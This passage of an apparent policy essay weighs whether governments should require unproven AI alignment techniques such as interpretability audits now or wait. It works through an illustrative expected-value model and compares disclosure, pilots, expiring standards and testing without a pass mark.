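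Casper and colleagues partly allow for this by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation governs how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. Limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now because they produce the missing information.

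Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including registering models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute. State laws in the US have since added several. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that these rules would burden developers by noting that the leading companies had already promised to do the most demanding parts. They also answer the worry that process rules lead to stricter ones, arguing that this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded policymakers.

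The distinction between process and substantive rules is useful, but a rule about an alignment technique can be either. A rule that developers must run an interpretability audit and publish the result is a process rule. It becomes substantive if a failed audit blocks the release. Even the process version can cause false reassurance, a risk that Casper and colleagues don't discuss when they describe the downsides of process rules as small. Requiring companies to report what they did is easier to defend than requiring them to use a particular unproven audit.

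Ball's February essay makes the strongest case for patience, and it doesn't depend on doubting the risks. Ball thinks AI could soon automate much of AI research, possibly leading to superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years, but doubts that policymakers could design effective standards for this and thinks an attempt would probably make safety worse. Ball also argues that more advanced AI will provide better technical tools, which will change which standards are possible, and that people will understand the technology better, which will change which standards are desirable. On this view, a standard written now would be worse than a later one and would soon be out of date.

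In June, Ball added that developers can learn what good safety practice looks like only from real use. For example, Anthropic released Fable with very strict safeguards and could have improved them quickly by seeing how people used the model.

This case is persuasive against naming a method in law, given how quickly techniques have risen and fallen. It is weaker against requiring anything at all, because rapid progress also makes models more dangerous while regulators wait. The June restrictions revealed another problem. With no standard in place, officials made decisions one model at a time, using criteria that nobody outside could see. Ball's February essay also calls for some oversight, proposing that independent auditors check whether companies follow the safety plans they publish.

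### A simple model of the choice

The model below is illustrative, with invented numbers. A government can require a technique now, or wait until it learns whether the technique works and require it only if it does.

- p is the chance that the technique works.
- B is the benefit of requiring it now if it works.
- F is the harm from false reliance on it if it doesn't.
- C is the cost of being locked into it if it doesn't.
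- k is the share of B that is left after waiting to learn the truth.

Requiring the technique now has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)(F + C). Waiting has an expected value of pkB, because the government avoids the harm but gets only part of the benefit. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − p)(F + C) > p(1 − k)B

The left side is the expected harm of requiring a technique that turns out not to work, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting.

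Suppose that p is 0.7, B is 10, F is 6 and C is 2. The left side is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and the right side is 7 × (1 − k). Waiting wins only if it forfeits less than about 34% of the benefit (2.4 / 7). So a technique that will probably work can still be worth waiting for, but not for long. The answer depends heavily on p:

| Chance that the technique works | Waiting wins if it forfeits less than |
|---|---|
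| 0.9 | 9% of the benefit |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 80% |

If p is below about 0.44, requiring the technique now does more harm than good on average, so waiting is better even if it means losing all the technique's potential benefits.

Short timelines favor acting now because they lower k. Suppose it takes a year to find out whether the technique works, and the benefit is spread evenly over the period before much more dangerous systems arrive. If those systems are five years away, waiting forfeits a fifth of the benefit, so k is 0.8 and waiting is worth 5.6, compared with 4.6 for acting now. If they are two years away, k is 0.5, waiting is worth 3.5, and the government should act now. The two choices are worth the same if the systems are 35 months away.

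But time can also be short because the technique will soon stop working on new models, and this isn't a reason to hurry. If the technique gives the same benefit each month but lasts two years instead of five, B falls from 10 to 4. The expected loss from a year's delay is still 1.4, less than the 2.4 at stake from a bad mandate, so the government should wait. People who say AI is moving too fast to wait and people who say it is moving too fast to regulate may be thinking of these two cases.

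### Where the model misleads

The model assumes that waiting will show whether the technique works. But if nobody is running or testing audits, regulators may learn almost nothing in a year. Suppose that k is 0.8, that there is only an even chance of learning whether the technique works, and that a government that hasn't found out requires it anyway, with 80% of the original benefits and harms. The value of waiting then drops from 5.6 to 4.64, barely better than acting now.

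Some things also become clear only through use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling up a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. In their model, scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* finds that a company that learns enough from full use of a system may do better to adopt it early, even if a better one might come along. A mandate could produce such learning by making every developer run the same audit, but only if someone records the failures. A mandate can also be repealed, unlike the scaling in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model.

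Their paper also raises the option of slowing down the AI systems instead of hurrying the safety technique, which the simple model leaves out. They study a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning or exactly how its interests differ from the public's. Among policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. The proof assumes that the regulator knows how to set the best cap given its own information, which would be hard for an agency that can't measure alignment. But a slower pace would raise k because more of the benefit would remain after the wait.

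The results of a pause for safety research are uncertain because nobody knows how fast the research will go. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two ways to deal with this. A risk ceiling fixes how much danger society accepts but leaves the length of the delay uncertain, while a deadline fixes the longest delay but leaves the danger uncertain. A government that promises to act "when the technique is ready" has chosen something like a ceiling. The accord instead sets a deadline of January 31, which leaves the quality of the standards uncertain.

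The formula also assumes that a technique either works or doesn't, but an audit may work on some faults and not on others. Nobody has measured p, B, F or C for any alignment technique, and a small difference in p can change the result substantially. Someone who puts p at 0.6 would accept losing 53% of the benefit by waiting, while someone who puts it at 0.8 would accept losing only 20%. The formula is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

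### Options between a mandate and nothing

A government can also take smaller steps, each of which changes a different part of the calculation.

| Option | Main effect in the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of methods | Raises k by shortening the wait | Companies may disclose selectively |
| Pilots | Lower F and C by limiting how many models rely on the technique | Volunteers may be unrepresentative |
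| Provisional standards that expire | Lower C | F stays the same until the standard expires |
| Mandatory testing without a pass mark | Lowers F and raises k | Gives up part of B |

Disclosure doesn't require anyone to trust an unproven technique, so it adds little to F or C. If developers publish their methods, detection rates and failed tests, others can learn sooner what works. In the example with dangerous systems two years away, cutting the wait from a year to six months would raise k from 0.5 to 0.75. Waiting would then be worth 5.25, more than the 4.6 from acting now. Amodei proposed this kind of disclosure for interpretability in 2025.

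The value of disclosure depends on somebody checking the claims. Ball compares unchecked disclosure to a law that makes Walmart publish its income but lets nobody audit it. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first release after California's disclosure rules took effect, and people were soon arguing online about whether the company had followed its own safety policy. An auditor could settle many such arguments.

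A pilot improves the estimate of p and limits the damage from a technique that fails, because only a few developers use it and nobody else relies on the result. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives this option some theoretical support. It looks for rules that hold up well even when companies know more than the regulator, and finds that a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experimentation can be enough. It compares this to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a new technology under supervision. A pilot of an audit would test the safeguard rather than the technology, but a hard limit on how many releases could depend on the audit would serve the same purpose.

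CAISI's voluntary reviews could have been a useful pilot. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models, including unreleased ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the Associated Press reports that it has since stopped publishing its research, so researchers and smaller developers aren't learning from the reviews, though officials may be.

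Provisional standards with expiry dates reduce the harm from lock-in. If an expiry date cut C from 2 to 0.5 in the original example, waiting would win only if it forfeited less than 28% of the benefit, instead of 34%. Removing C altogether would lower the figure only to 26%, because false reliance is the larger harm and can do damage before the standard expires. An expiry date is therefore useful if methods are likely to improve, but offers little protection if the current method doesn't work. It also does little if officials renew the standard automatically, so renewal should require new evidence, such as a test on the latest models by people who didn't develop the technique.

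Mandatory testing requires developers to run a specified test and report the result, but no score blocks a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that reviewing a model without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. That is right if the test is good, since a company could find a serious fault and release the model anyway. If nobody knows how good the test is, a pass mark could certify faulty models and hold back sound ones. Publishing the results would also create some consequences, because customers, insurers and courts could use them. The results should include the test's known error rates, or people may treat a tested model as an approved one and bring back much of F.

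A government could combine these options by requiring a test without a pass mark for a fixed period while evaluators find out whether it works. In the two-year timeline, acting now is worth 4.6 and waiting is worth 3.5. Suppose the interim rule recovers half of the benefit lost by waiting, and does only 1 unit of harm if the technique fails, compared with 8 under an immediate mandate. The combination is then worth 0.7 × 7.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 4.95, more than either alternative. An immediate mandate would still be better if the interim rule recovered less than 40% of the lost benefit, which might happen if companies ran the test and ignored the results.
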